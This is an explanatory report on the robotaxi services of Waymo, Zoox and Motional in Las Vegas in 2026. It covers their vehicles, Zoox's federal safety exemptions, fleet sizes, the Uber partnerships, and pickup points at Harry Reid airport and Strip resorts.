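Waymo's previous system, used on its Jaguars, has 29 cameras and five lidars. The new system has 42% fewer sensors in all, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*, but Waymo says the new sensors have better range and resolution. The main camera, for example, has a 17-megapixel imager that Waymo considers a generation ahead of other car cameras, particularly in low light. This should help on the Strip, where dark pavement and huge, bright signs appear in the same picture.

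Cost is the other reason for the change. Electrek reports a target of less than $20,000 per vehicle for the self-driving hardware. It also says the Ojai has an easier-to-clean interior, a bigger battery, faster charging and a modular design that simplifies repairs. These features all keep a car on the road for more hours. In Las Vegas, the battery and charging speed may matter most because of the summer heat.

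### Inside the car

Riders can set the temperature, legroom and audio in the app before the car arrives, and Waymo saves the settings for later rides. They can use a screen in the car to control the cabin and interior lights or to have the car pull over. They can also play their own music through Spotify or YouTube Music.

In the summer of 2026, Waymo added Gemini, Google's AI assistant, to the Ojai. Passengers can ask it to change the temperature or tell them about something along the route. Gemini is separate from the Waymo Driver, which drives the car.

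On 6 October, Waymo announced a silver version of the Ojai with soft leatherette seats, carpeted floors, rear armrests and a wireless phone charger. It expected the new version to begin carrying riders in Las Vegas, San Francisco and Los Angeles within weeks. Waymo has not confirmed in later posts that it has arrived.

For riders with disabilities, Waymo (2026) describes braille markings, screen reader compatibility, and a handle built into the seat for getting in and out. Riders can also choose how detailed the spoken announcements are during a trip. These features are most useful to people who are blind or have low vision, and to people who can get into a seat with a little help.

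Waymo has offered vehicles for riders who have to stay in their wheelchairs in San Francisco since at least 2023, but its Las Vegas announcements don't mention any. Nevada's rules don't require it to have one there. Anyone who can't transfer to a car seat would be wise to contact Waymo before relying on it and to have another ride in mind.

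## How does Zoox's service work?

Zoox carries up to four passengers in an electric vehicle designed from scratch as a robotaxi, with no steering wheel or pedals. As of early December 2026, it sells rides around the Strip, in downtown Las Vegas and to the airport, through its own app and through Uber. Its rides were free for the first eleven months, largely because the vehicle's design did not comply with federal safety rules.

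### The vehicle

The vehicle is "toaster-shaped", according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas*. It has no driver's seat, and passengers sit on two benches that face each other. Interior cameras check that the cabin is clean before the next rider gets in, and the system alerts people who leave a phone behind.

The vehicle has no front or rear and can travel in either direction, so it can leave a narrow bay without turning around. Zoox says this could make its fleet more efficient, according to eWeek's *Zoox Robotaxi Refresh Hinges on NHTSA Decision for Driverless Design*. It should help most in crowded resort driveways, where a three-point turn would hold up other traffic. Both sides have the same wide doors, and the vehicle opens only those on the safer side of the street.

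Cameras, lidar and radar sit at the corners of the vehicle, so they cover the street equally well whichever way it is going. The vehicle can reach 75 miles per hour, according to a Reuters story in Carrier Management (2026), but Hawkins's *Zoox’s robotaxis are open for business in Las Vegas* reports that it usually stays at or below 45.

Nobody inside a Zoox robotaxi can take over the driving, not even a Zoox employee, because it has no steering wheel or brake pedal. Employees have accompanied some riders. *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026* (Herger, 2026) describes a fifth Zoox ride that was the first without an employee on board.

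Help has to come from outside the vehicle. Conditions that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal auto safety regulator, set in 2025 required a trained remote assistant to be ready at all times to make any vehicle stop, stay stopped or pull over. Zoox's staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short jobs, such as recovering it from a bad spot. Zoox also needed field crews that could reach any vehicle and move it out of the way. Moving a stalled Zoox takes people with the right equipment, whereas someone could in principle get into a stalled Waymo and drive it away.

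### Why Zoox needed federal permission

Carmakers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which NHTSA publishes. A company may not sell a vehicle or use it commercially unless it meets every standard that applies. Many of the standards were written for vehicles with a human driver. The brake standard, for example, requires a pedal, and others require mirrors and windshield wipers. These requirements aren't a problem for Waymo's cars because they still have a steering wheel and pedals.

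Zoox first tried to do without an exemption. According to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*, it certified its vehicle in 2022, reasoning that a vehicle no human would drive didn't need manual controls. NHTSA disagreed and opened an inquiry. Zoox's argument had some basis, since NHTSA had already accepted that such a vehicle could omit the driver's seat and at least some of the controls. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (5 June 2025), Zoox still defended its reading of the standards but asked for an exemption "in order to resolve this matter".

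Zoox requested an exemption for demonstrations. NHTSA had used this procedure for imported vehicles, including 347 self-driving ones between 2016 and 2024, and began accepting requests for American-built vehicles in 2025. It granted Zoox's request on 4 August 2025 and then closed the inquiry, on the condition that Zoox cover or remove any statement that the vehicles met all the standards.

Zoox could now carry the public, but not for money. In its letter granting the request, NHTSA (2025) prohibited "revenue-generating fares" and attached other conditions:

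- Zoox could run no more than 50 vehicles at once until it had submitted a month of operating data and met with the agency.
- In Clark County, it could use only roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less.
- It could not carry children under eight, and older children had to ride with an adult.
- It had to stop operating in heavy rain, snow, fog or smoke, when winds exceeded 25 miles per hour, or when sand or debris covered the road.

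Las Vegas gets little rain, but strong desert winds are common there in spring, so the weather condition may have mattered more than it first seems.

To charge fares, Zoox needed a different exemption. It applied on 22 August 2025, less than three weeks after it received the first and before it opened to the public. Of the four grounds the law allows, Zoox chose the one for companies that the standards would prevent from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. This meant showing that leaving out the pedal, mirrors and wipers didn't make its vehicle less safe overall. The exemption also had to serve the public interest. According to the Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026), the application covered parts of eight standards, which deal with defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, window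 glass and two kinds of crash protection.

The process took 11 months. NHTSA asked Zoox for more information, published the application in March 2026 and received 120 public comments. Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox had planned to start paid service by the end of 2025 but had stopped committing to that date by the time it opened to the public.

### What the commercial exemption allows

NHTSA announced its decision on 30 July 2026. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers the same eight standards (NHTSA, notice of grant, 2026). It lets Zoox put a national total of up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial use (NHTSA, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*). Headlines that gave the number as 5,000 were adding the two years together.

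NHTSA sets some of Zoox's operating rules outside the two-year exemption, in documents called Operational Authorizations. It can update and expand these "as Zoox's ADS [automated driving system] technology matures," so Zoox could start under tight limits and ask for wider ones later without applying for a new exemption.

A summary by a law firm, Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, lists many of the conditions, and Carrier Management adds several more:

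- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and all remote operators must be in the United States.
- The vehicles can't operate in adverse weather.
- Children under eight can't ride alone.
- Zoox must report crashes within set deadlines and hand over video of them.
- It must send monthly reports on events such as unplanned shutdowns of the self-driving system, lane departures and traffic citations.
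- It must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases before they happen.
- It must publish maps of where its vehicles operate.
- It can't sell the vehicles to the public.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA identifies an imminent safety risk.

The rule on children appears looser than the 2025 rule, which barred children under eight from the vehicles. Zoox can be stricter than its regulator, so families should check the company's own rules first.

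The exemption is better evidence about the vehicle than about how well the software drives. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle". But he added that the agency still wanted to make sure the self-driving system would "operate appropriately", and said it could withdraw the exemption over major safety problems. No federal standard yet defines how well a self-driving system has to drive, and the monthly reports are partly meant to help NHTSA write one.

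On the same day, NHTSA issued a rule that probably mattered just as much to Las Vegas. It lets the agency's administrator apply a commercial exemption to vehicles a company built before receiving it, whereas previously only vehicles built afterward could qualify. Without this change, Zoox would presumably have had to replace its existing fleet before it could charge fares. It began charging them ten days after the exemption took effect.

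### From five free stops to a paid service

Zoox tested its vehicles in Las Vegas for two years before opening the service to the public on 10 September 2025. Employees rode first, followed by their friends and families, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. At the public launch, anyone with the Zoox app could book a free ride, but only between five places: Resorts World, Topgolf, New York-New York, Luxor and the entertainment complex AREA15. The longest trip was about three miles.

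At that point it worked more like an on-demand shuttle than a taxi. Riders chose a stop from a list and went to that property's ride-hailing zone. Resorts World and AREA15 had areas just for Zoox, where an employee greeted riders and helped them with the app, according to The Robot Report.

Zoox then expanded by adding stops rather than whole neighborhoods. It announced more Strip hotels and venues in March 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Zoox to Widen Robotaxi Footprint With San Francisco, Vegas Expansion* (2026). By mid-May, it had 15 pickup and dropoff points, according to the travel site Upgraded Points.

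Zoox began charging for rides on 10 August in Las Vegas, its first paid city. This made it the first company in the United States to charge for rides in self-driving vehicles without driver controls, as Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Levy Fares, in US First for Controls-Free Taxis* (2026) noted. Zoox still needed permits from two California state agencies, according to InsideEVs, so rides in San Francisco remained free.

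Airport service followed in September. Focal News' *Zoox Robotaxis Roll Into Downtown Las Vegas and Arts District* (2026) reported that Zoox added downtown Las Vegas and the nearby Arts District on 12 November. This extended its service area north of Sahara Avenue, where Waymo's zone ends. Zoox also introduced a new version of its vehicle with a lighter interior. It extended its daily hours to 6 a.m. to 3 a.m., so someone leaving a casino at 4 a.m. or heading for a dawn flight still needs another ride.

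It is unclear whether riders can now choose any address. When Herger rode from the Aria to the Wynn on 5 September, Zoox still served only a few predetermined locations, and the Aria's pickup point was on a basement level. The November announcement described whole districts rather than individual stops, so Zoox may now pick riders up at ordinary addresses, or it may just have added a few stops in each district. Until Zoox is more specific, it is safer for riders to expect to walk to and from a listed stop.

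In the app, riders can choose the color of the vehicle's lights and a sound to help them find it in a crowded bay. The app also shows the license plate number. Once riders have paired a phone over Bluetooth, the vehicles on their later trips recognize it.

### How many vehicles and riders

Zoox's Las Vegas fleet grew much more slowly than its list of stops. At launch in September 2025, Jesse Levinson, Zoox's co-founder and chief technology officer, told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the company had "a few dozen" robotaxis on the road. In August 2026, Zoox had roughly 50 in the city and just over 100 nationwide. When it expanded in November, it didn't say how many robotaxis it would add, but its state permit limits it to 100.

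Fifty vehicles aren't many for the Strip. Herger found that the app often had none available in September, even though rides were no longer free.

Zoox's rider counts are harder to use because the company combines its cities. KTNV reported that by early August 2026, Zoox had carried nearly one million riders and covered more than three million miles in Las Vegas, San Francisco, Austin and Miami. The total was about 350,000 riders in March, so Zoox added some 650,000 in about five months, or between 4,000 and 5,000 a day. That growth is impressive for a fleet of about 100, but nearly all of it came while rides were free. Zoox also counts riders rather than trips, so a group of four presumably adds four to the total. Waymo was giving about 500,000 trips a week at the time.

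Upgraded Points reported 350,000 riders since the Las Vegas launch. That figure may include riders in other cities, because eWeek reported nearly the same number for Zoox's whole fleet.

### Why Zoox builds its own vehicle

Zoox designs and builds its vehicles, writes the software, runs the depots and handles customer support. It assembles the vehicles in a former bus factory in Hayward, California, according to Value the Markets' *Amazon's Zoox launches its robotaxi service in Las Vegas*. Most of Zoox's competitors share this work with other companies. Waymo, for example, buys vehicles from Jaguar, Hyundai and Zeekr's parent company Geely, installs its own self-driving system and lets partners run some of its depots.

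Supporters of this approach can point to the cabin, which gives passengers the space a driver would take up, and to a vehicle that never needs to turn around. Levinson told Axios that because Zoox is vertically integrated, it "can do things that other companies can't." Zoox also told NHTSA that owning every vehicle lets it fix a safety problem quickly across the whole fleet. Waymo can do this too, so it sets Zoox apart from companies that sell cars to the public more than from its main rival. Over the long run, a company that does everything itself doesn't have to share its profits with a carmaker or a depot operator.

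Amazon seems to have been persuaded by the vehicle, at least in 2020, when it bought Zoox for $1.2 billion. Levinson said Amazon wouldn't have bought the company without it.

One drawback of Zoox's control-free vehicle is that the company spent years seeking permission to charge for rides, while Waymo was selling them in ordinary cars. Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, applied for an exemption for its own control-free shuttle, the Origin, but shut down without getting one.

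Money is the bigger problem. Levinson expects Zoox to spend "double-digit billions", or at least $10 billion, on scaling up. Ten billion dollars would be $2 million per vehicle if spread over the 5,000 that the exemption allows, or $100,000 per vehicle if spread over 100,000. The plan makes financial sense only if Zoox builds an enormous number of vehicles, and so far it has built just over 100. It hopes to make 10,000 a year eventually, but the exemption would let it use only a quarter of that output.

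NHTSA may remove that limit. It has proposed or planned changes to most of the standards that Zoox can't meet, and it says individual exemptions may no longer be necessary once it has finished. Zoox would then be free of the annual cap and the uncertainty about what happens after July 2028. Rivals could also build vehicles without controls and skip the wait that Zoox went through.

The evidence so far suggests that the design has made Zoox's ride distinctive but hasn't made the service cheaper or larger. Whether that changes depends mostly on the factory and on how long Amazon will keep funding Zoox. Amazon has other expensive projects, including data centers and chips for AI, and it didn't respond when Axios asked about Levinson's spending estimate.

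### Zoox rides on Uber

Zoox's agreement with Uber, which the companies announced on 11 March 2026, is the main exception to its habit of doing everything itself. The multi-year deal was Zoox's first with an outside ride-hailing company, but the companies didn't disclose how they would split the revenue, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026). They promised to launch in Las Vegas "this summer" and in Los Angeles by mid-2027, and said Zoox would keep its own app in both cities.

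The Las Vegas launch came on 16 November, about eight weeks after the end of summer. Permitting may have caused some of the delay, since Uber's subsidiary got state approval only in late August.

Uber customers can't order a Zoox directly. They may get one when they request an UberX, Comfort, Electric, Comfort Electric or Wait & Save ride, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026). Turning on autonomous rides in the app's ride preferences improves the odds but doesn't guarantee a match. The service covers parts of the city including the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026). Riders who specifically want a Zoox can order one through Zoox's app.

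Uber gives Zoox access to visitors who already have the Uber app and wouldn't download another one for a three-day trip. Zoox's limited coverage is also less of a nuisance on Uber, because Uber can send a human driver for trips the Zoox app doesn't offer, such as a ride to a suburb.

But Zoox gives up some control over its customers, and presumably some of each fare. It was already short of vehicles at busy times in September, so more requests at those times won't help it much. The agreement should be worth more at quiet times, when Uber can fill vehicles that would otherwise sit empty. It will become more valuable if Zoox's factory starts producing vehicles faster than its own app can find riders.

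## What do Motional and Uber offer?

The Motional cars that Uber customers can book in Las Vegas have had no safety driver since 2 December 2026. In *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless*, Dnistran quotes Uber's president, Andrew Macdonald, calling them "fully driverless robotaxis". Motional confirmed the change two days later, according to *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas* (Nam, 2026). The service is now driverless like Waymo's and Zoox's, but it is much smaller, with fewer than two dozen cars operating ten hours a day. Motional's earlier rides on Uber had an employee behind the wheel, so older reviews don't describe the current service.

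### From Lyft to Uber

Motional has a longer history of public rides in Las Vegas than either of its rivals. Its *Las Vegas* page dates those rides to 2018, on the ride-hailing network Lyft. Hyundai and the car parts supplier Aptiv set up Motional as a joint venture in 2020, so the company presumably counts rides from an earlier Aptiv program. Motional's current car, the electric Hyundai Ioniq 5, joined Lyft in August 2022 and Uber that December. The Uber rides began with safety drivers, and Motional aimed to offer driverless rides to the public in 2023.

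It missed that goal by about three years. Aptiv stopped funding the company, and in 2024 Motional paused its commercial service and cut roughly 40% of its workforce, according to The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026). Hyundai became the majority owner the same year. CFi.CN's *Motional AI加持现代制造 加速Robotaxi规模化* (2026) says Motional paused because its technology could operate safely but was too expensive to expand at a profit. Cost may not have been the only problem, since Motional later rebuilt its driving software as well as looking for cheaper hardware.

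The early service was also small. Motional says it gave just over 130,000 rides through Lyft and Uber in more than six years, which is about 60 a day. Waymo now gives that 130,000 nationwide in about two days.

Before public rides resumed in March 2026, Motional was testing cars in Las Vegas with nobody in the driver's seat. It told people they might see one pulling into their hotel or passing the Fremont Street Experience downtown. Uber customers still rode with safety drivers, and Major, Motional's chief executive, described that phase as a way to collect riders' feedback. Lamba (2026) reported in *Uber And Motional Launch Commercial Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* that the companies expected to go driverless by late 2026, which they did with four weeks to spare.

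According to Motional's *Put to the Test*, the company first had its safety work reviewed by Hyundai, Uber and the German testing company TÜV SÜD. Hyundai and Uber had a stake in the launch, so TÜV SÜD's review is the closest of the three to an independent opinion.

### Getting a ride

A customer requests an UberX, Uber Comfort, Uber Electric or Uber Comfort Electric as usual. If Uber matches the trip with a robotaxi, the customer can accept it in the app or choose a human driver instead. As with Zoox, opting in under Ride Preferences in the app's settings improves the odds of a match, according to Uber.

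However, a rider hoping for one of Motional's Hyundais may be matched with a Zoox vehicle instead, because Uber offers both under the same four ride types.

After accepting, the rider can follow the car on the app's map. When the rider opens the door, a recorded voice welcomes them and explains how to buckle up and start the trip from the Uber app or a touchscreen in the car. The main screen then shows the route and what the sensors have detected, including pedestrians, traffic signals and construction cones. The voice and screens work in English, Spanish, French and Korean, which should help in a city with so many foreign visitors. Riders can also play ad-free music from iHeartRadio. If something goes wrong, they can reach a person through the Uber app.

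*Motional goes fully driverless on Uber in Las Vegas* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that there is no waitlist. That is an advantage over Waymo for weekend visitors, but most people who opt in will probably still get a human driver. If Motional had 20 cars available and each gave 19 rides a day, about Waymo's national average in February, it would provide 380 rides a day in a city with more than 100,000 daily arrivals.

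### Area, hours and fleet

The service covers casino pickup zones on the Strip, downtown Las Vegas and some shopping districts, including Town Square, south of the main resorts. Zoox also serves downtown, but Waymo doesn't. The cars don't yet serve the airport or use highways, according to AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026), an automated news summary.

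Motional's biggest limitation is its hours. Its cars are available from noon to 10 p.m., or 10 hours a day, compared with 21 for Zoox. That schedule misses the morning rush to convention halls and most of the night, including the hours after a late show. Motional plans to add hours but has given no date.

Riders can get fewer than two dozen Motional cars through Uber, according to AiSeek. That is under 3% of the 1,000 vehicles that Nevada allows Uber's subsidiary Aviari. A Motional spokesperson told Dnistran that the company aimed to have hundreds of robotaxis by the end of 2026, but that figure combines Las Vegas with Pittsburgh and includes cars used for testing and development.

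Motional plans to add some cars in the coming weeks and to expand further in Las Vegas in 2027. It doesn't expect to grow quickly until it has a new vehicle platform, developed with Hyundai, that uses cheaper sensors and computers. The state permit is therefore unlikely to restrict it soon.

### The car

Motional uses a version of the Ioniq 5 that it and Hyundai designed for ride-hailing. Dnistran reports in *Hyundai's Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Could Be Your Next Uber In Las Vegas* that Hyundai builds it in the United States. It looks much like the consumer Ioniq 5, apart from the sensors. When Hyundai and Motional unveiled the robotaxi in 2021, they said it had more than 30 sensors, including cameras, radars and lidars, though the count may have changed since.

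The car keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the federal safety standards, so Motional didn't need the kind of exemption that Zoox had to wait for before it could charge fares. Uber and Motional describe the car as capable of Level 4 automation. On the scale published by the engineering body SAE International, Level 4 means the system can drive without a person ready to take over, but only within its operational design domain, which may not include the airport.

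Nam notes that the Ioniq 5 has a five-star rating from NHTSA and the top award from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. These results suggest that the car protects its occupants well in a crash, but they are little evidence of how well Motional's software avoids one.

### The rebuilt software

Self-driving software has traditionally consisted of separately built programs that run in sequence. One program finds objects in the sensor data, another tracks them from moment to moment, another predicts where they will go, and a planner chooses the car's path. This makes faults easier to locate, but each program passes on only a simplified version of what it received. If a pedestrian walks behind a parked bus and the tracking program stops tracking them, the prediction program can't predict where they will go, even if their feet are still visible on camera under the bus.

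Fixing such problems takes a lot of work because engineers adjust each program by hand, and an improvement in one may disrupt the next. They have to make further adjustments for each new city, where the junctions and driving habits are unfamiliar.

Since the restructuring, Motional has moved toward large neural networks that learn these tasks from driving data. Motional describes using one model to identify, locate and track all the relevant objects around the car, and greatly enlarging the network that predicts their behavior. It calls the intended result Large Driving Models. It trains its system partly through supervised learning, in which the software learns from examples with correct answers, and partly through reinforcement learning, in which it practices in simulation and is scored on its driving.

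Motional's main claim for this approach is that it will scale globally. In principle, the company could prepare for a new city mostly by collecting more data and retraining, with much less hand-tuning. CFi.CN adds that Motional shares data with the Hyundai teams that develop driver assistance for ordinary cars, which could give it far more data than a small robotaxi fleet collects.

The claim is plausible, but Motional has yet to demonstrate it commercially. It carries the public in only one city, where its cars have driven for years. It is testing in Pittsburgh without a date for driverless rides there. TechSpot reports that Major declined to name the next cities. A quick launch in a place where Motional has little experience would be much better evidence. It is also unclear how much of the older design remains in the Las Vegas cars, since Motional describes its work on tracking as "building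 towards" a system that learns the whole task.

Engineers can find it hard to tell why a learned model made a particular decision. If a car brakes for no obvious reason, there may be no single rule to inspect. In a *Nature* paper, Motional and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology propose a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network, meant to make such models easier to interpret. Motional has also released a public dataset of rare driving situations, which a model may handle badly because it has seen few examples of them.

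Motional reports more than one million autonomous miles in Las Vegas. That includes miles with safety drivers aboard, and the company hasn't disclosed the driverless share, according to AiSeek. Some of the miles also date from 2022 and 2023, before the rebuild, so the total is weaker evidence about the current software than it seems.

### Who does what

Unlike Waymo and Zoox, Motional has a carmaker install its self-driving hardware, on Hyundai's assembly line. CFi.CN considers this a cost advantage. Motional supplies the driving system and runs the remote assistance. Its remote staff can suggest, for example, that a car avoid a certain road, but they don't steer.

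Uber finds the passengers, decides which trips go to a robotaxi and provides customer support. It also sets the price, since riders pay through its app and its subsidiary Aviari holds the state permit, which requires it to file rates. Riders pay the same as for an ordinary Uber of that type, so for now the companies keep any saving from not paying a driver. How they divide it isn't public.

It is less clear who cleans and maintains the cars between trips. Uber has experience with this work, because it does it for the Waymo cars on its app in Atlanta and Austin. But coverage of the Las Vegas launch describes the cars as Motional's fleet, and Motional has an operation in the city from its years of testing, so Motional may well do the work itself.

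### Relying on Uber

Using Uber makes sense for a company with so few cars. A Motional app would show no cars available most of the time and none after 10 p.m., so visitors would soon delete it. On Uber, human drivers take the trips that Motional's cars can't, as they do for Zoox. Motional also saves the cost of attracting customers. According to TechSpot, Major told The New York Times that she wanted people to get rides "in an ordinary way, the way that they're used to already".

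The drawback is that Motional needs Uber much more than Uber needs Motional. Uber announced its deal with Zoox two days before Motional's return in March, and Zoox reached the Las Vegas app in November, two weeks before Motional went driverless. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., that made Las Vegas the first US city where Uber customers can get driverless cars from two partners. Lamba also reported an agreement that week between Uber, Nissan and the British company Wayve for a pilot in Tokyo. If Motional asked for a larger share of each fare, Uber could send more trips to Zoox or to human drivers. Zoox could concentrate on its own app if Uber made it a bad offer, but Motional, which used to offer rides through Lyft as well, would have no other way to reach riders in Las Vegas.

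Motional has some protection from the ten-year agreement it announced with Uber in October 2022. Uber also has a reason to keep several suppliers viable, since a dominant one could demand better terms or, like Waymo in Las Vegas, do without Uber. Still, a long agreement doesn't guarantee many trips. Motional's bargaining position will depend on whether it can offer Uber more cars, or cheaper ones, than its rivals can.

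Motional needs Hyundai's money for that, and here its position is less secure. *Motional's CES self-driving demo crucial to reviving market confidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai's operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 fell 17.7% from a year earlier, and that its shares in late November were about 68% below their June peak. Hyundai's executive chair, Chung Euisun, admitted on 3 December that the group was "lagging behind" Tesla and Chinese carmakers in self-driving, and said it could catch up in about two years. Major has called making a profit from Level 4 cars a problem nobody in the industry has solved. Hyundai may be willing to wait, but Motional has already lost one of its two founding backers because it took too long.

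## Which robotaxis serve the airport, the Strip's resorts and the stadium?

As of early December 2026, riders can take Zoox or Waymo, but not Motional, to and from Harry Reid International Airport. All three companies serve resorts on the Strip. Zoox runs mainly between named stops, while Waymo accepts destinations throughout its zone. Waymo also has its own pickup area at Allegiant Stadium.

### Why a permit to drive doesn't include a place to stop

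A state permit covers public roads, but most visitors to Las Vegas want to be dropped off at the airport terminal, which belongs to Clark County, or at a hotel entrance, which belongs to the resort. The Strip has very little curb where a car can legally load passengers, so a trip to a casino usually ends in a private driveway or garage.

A company needs the county's permission to use the airport, although the county "does not authorize this type of transportation on our roadways", a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Uber began operating in southern Nevada in September 2015, but the county kept it out of the airport, then called McCarran, because Uber wouldn't accept permit wording that could have exposed its drivers' identities, according to Insurance Journal (2015). The county did let in Uber's competitor Lyft. Uber drivers made the trip anyway, and the county had counted nearly 1,600 unauthorized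 rides by 1 December, shortly before the two sides reached an agreement. A robotaxi company is unlikely to make unauthorized trips by accident, because it decides centrally where its whole fleet may stop.

Resorts decide for themselves whether to allow robotaxis and don't have to explain their decisions. If a hotel appears as a stop in a company's app, its owner presumably accepts the service, but the listing doesn't show whether the owner and the company have a formal contract or whether either pays the other.

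### Zoox at the airport

Zoox became the first driverless service at Harry Reid International Airport on 3 September 2026. It had spent several months testing and mapping around the airport while working with the county to meet the requirements, according to AviationPros' *Zoox Launches First Fully Driverless Robotaxi Service at Las Vegas Airport*.

James Chrisley, the county's director of aviation, welcomed Zoox as "a first for this technology in an airport environment". Zoox was the first robotaxi service at Harry Reid, and perhaps the first at any airport to use vehicles without a steering wheel, but Waymo was already carrying passengers to and from Phoenix's airport. Chrisley also said the service would help the airport learn how driverless cars can operate alongside its other transportation. The county seems to regard Zoox partly as a trial, which may be why it didn't admit every company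 at once.

At Terminal 1, Zoox picks passengers up on Level 0, below baggage claim, and drops them off on the departures and ticketing level. At Terminal 3, it does both on Level 0, outside baggage claim, so departing passengers have to go up to Level 2 for security.

The airport has put up signs to the Zoox locations, KTNV reported on the first day. Arriving passengers can follow those rather than the ride share signs, which lead to the parking garages where human Uber and Lyft drivers wait. The Zoox app also directs riders to the right area.

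Luggage in a Zoox goes on the cabin floor. Zoox says a full vehicle has room for about one piece per passenger, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*. Four people with two large suitcases each would probably need a second vehicle.

Zoox's airport service at first ran only to the Strip and a few nearby venues. On 30 October, Harry Reid International Airport's *Taxi & Ride Share* page still described it as running to "select Strip destinations". Zoox added downtown Las Vegas two weeks later, but it is unconfirmed whether riders can book a direct trip between downtown and the terminals.

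### Waymo at the airport

Waymo began serving Harry Reid International Airport on 21 October, 48 days after Zoox, and picks up and drops off at Terminals 1 and 3. McCarthy's *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* describes designated zones for autonomous vehicles on the ground level of both terminals. The ground level is probably Level 0, where Zoox also picks up, but it is unconfirmed whether the companies share a curb or whether Waymo drops off and picks up on the same level.

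Some people who can ride with Waymo in Las Vegas may not yet be able to book an airport trip. In its notice, Waymo said it was offering access "to a limited number of riders to begin with" and would gradually include everyone. When it began serving San Antonio's airport earlier in the year, by contrast, it said that anyone who could ride in the city could also use the airport service. However, the Las Vegas airport said on its page on 30 October that rides were available to "current Waymo riders in Las Vegas", which sounds like all of them. Riders can check by entering the airport in the app before they travel.

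Waymo's state application covered Henderson Executive Airport as well, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026). Waymo has announced service only at Harry Reid.

The table compares the robotaxi locations with those for ordinary Uber and Lyft rides.

| Service | Terminal 1 | Terminal 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zoox pickup | Level 0, below baggage claim | Level 0, outside baggage claim |
| Zoox dropoff | Departures and ticketing level | Level 0, outside baggage claim |
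| Waymo pickup | Ground level | Ground level |
| Waymo dropoff | Level unconfirmed | Level unconfirmed |
| Uber and Lyft pickup | Parking garage, Level 2 | Parking garage, Level V (Valet) |
| Uber and Lyft dropoff | Departures curb | Departures curb |

Riders need to choose the right terminal when they book, because they can't walk between terminals. The free shuttle runs every 20 to 30 minutes and the trip takes about 10 minutes, so anyone who requests a pickup at the wrong terminal will almost certainly miss it.

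### What the airport charges

The amount the county charges robotaxi companies to use the airport is unconfirmed. State law allows an airport fee, and Zoox has warned riders that it may add a charge for trips to or from Harry Reid, KTNV reported in August. The report gave no amount, and it is unclear how much of any charge would go to the county.

Zoox's warning also covered the Sphere and T-Mobile Arena, which aren't county property. Robotaxi riders may therefore pay extra at private venues too, whether the money goes to the venue or to Zoox.

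### Motional, Uber and Tesla at the airport

Motional's cars didn't serve the airport when they went driverless on 2 December, and the airport's page didn't list the company in October. Motional's predecessor, Aptiv, had got there long before Motional's current rivals, though. Craig (2020) reported in *McCarran trials self-driving* that in January 2020 Aptiv was preparing to carry selected passengers to and from the airport in self-driving cars. The pilot was meant to help the airport and Aptiv learn how robotaxis could fit into the airport's ground transportation. Motional hasn't announced a date for returning.

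Uber's human drivers have permission to serve the airport, but that permission doesn't automatically extend to driverless cars. AviationPros lists Aviari, the Uber subsidiary with the state permit, among the companies that need separate authorization from the county.

It is also unconfirmed whether the Uber app can match riders at the terminal with a Zoox. Zoox has its own authorization, but Uber would be selling the ride. Coverage of the partnership's launch in November didn't mention the airport, so Zoox's own app is the safer choice there.

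Tesla also needs county authorization, and the airport's October page didn't list its robotaxis. Visitors may still see Teslas carrying passengers there for the Vegas Loop, whose tunnels connect the Convention Center with nearby resorts. Brown writes on the engineering site Electronics360 that human drivers operate the Loop's cars.

### Which resorts each company serves

Zoox has the clearest list. Its early tests ran on a loop of about a mile, later extended to five miles. By the autumn of 2026 it had 15 stops besides the airport, according to Las Vegas Then and Now's *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas*:

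- **Northern Strip:** Fontainebleau, Resorts World, Wynn and the Fashion Show Mall.
- **Central and southern Strip:** Bellagio, Aria, MGM Grand, New York-New York, Excalibur, Luxor and Mandalay Bay.
- **Off the Strip:** the Convention Center, the Sphere, Topgolf and AREA15.

The Convention Center stop is at the West Hall, according to Upgraded Points. The complex is large, so people attending trade shows in other halls may have a long walk.

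Ownership appears to determine which hotels are on the list more than location does. MGM Resorts operates all seven of the central and southern hotels, while Caesars Entertainment, which runs Caesars Palace, Flamingo, Harrah's and Paris among others, has none on the list. A likely explanation is that an agreement, refusal or unfinished negotiation with a large owner affects several hotels at once. This leaves a gap in the middle of the Strip, so someone staying at Caesars Palace has to walk next door to Bellagio.

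Zoox's arrangements with the properties vary. In 2025, the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox Las Vegas robotaxi* described staffed kiosks at Resorts World and AREA15. These kiosks are the best evidence of formal agreements, because Zoox needed space for them and not just permission to pass through. At other properties, its vehicles may use the regular ride-hailing area. The list predates the November expansion, and the exact stops in downtown and the Arts District are unconfirmed.

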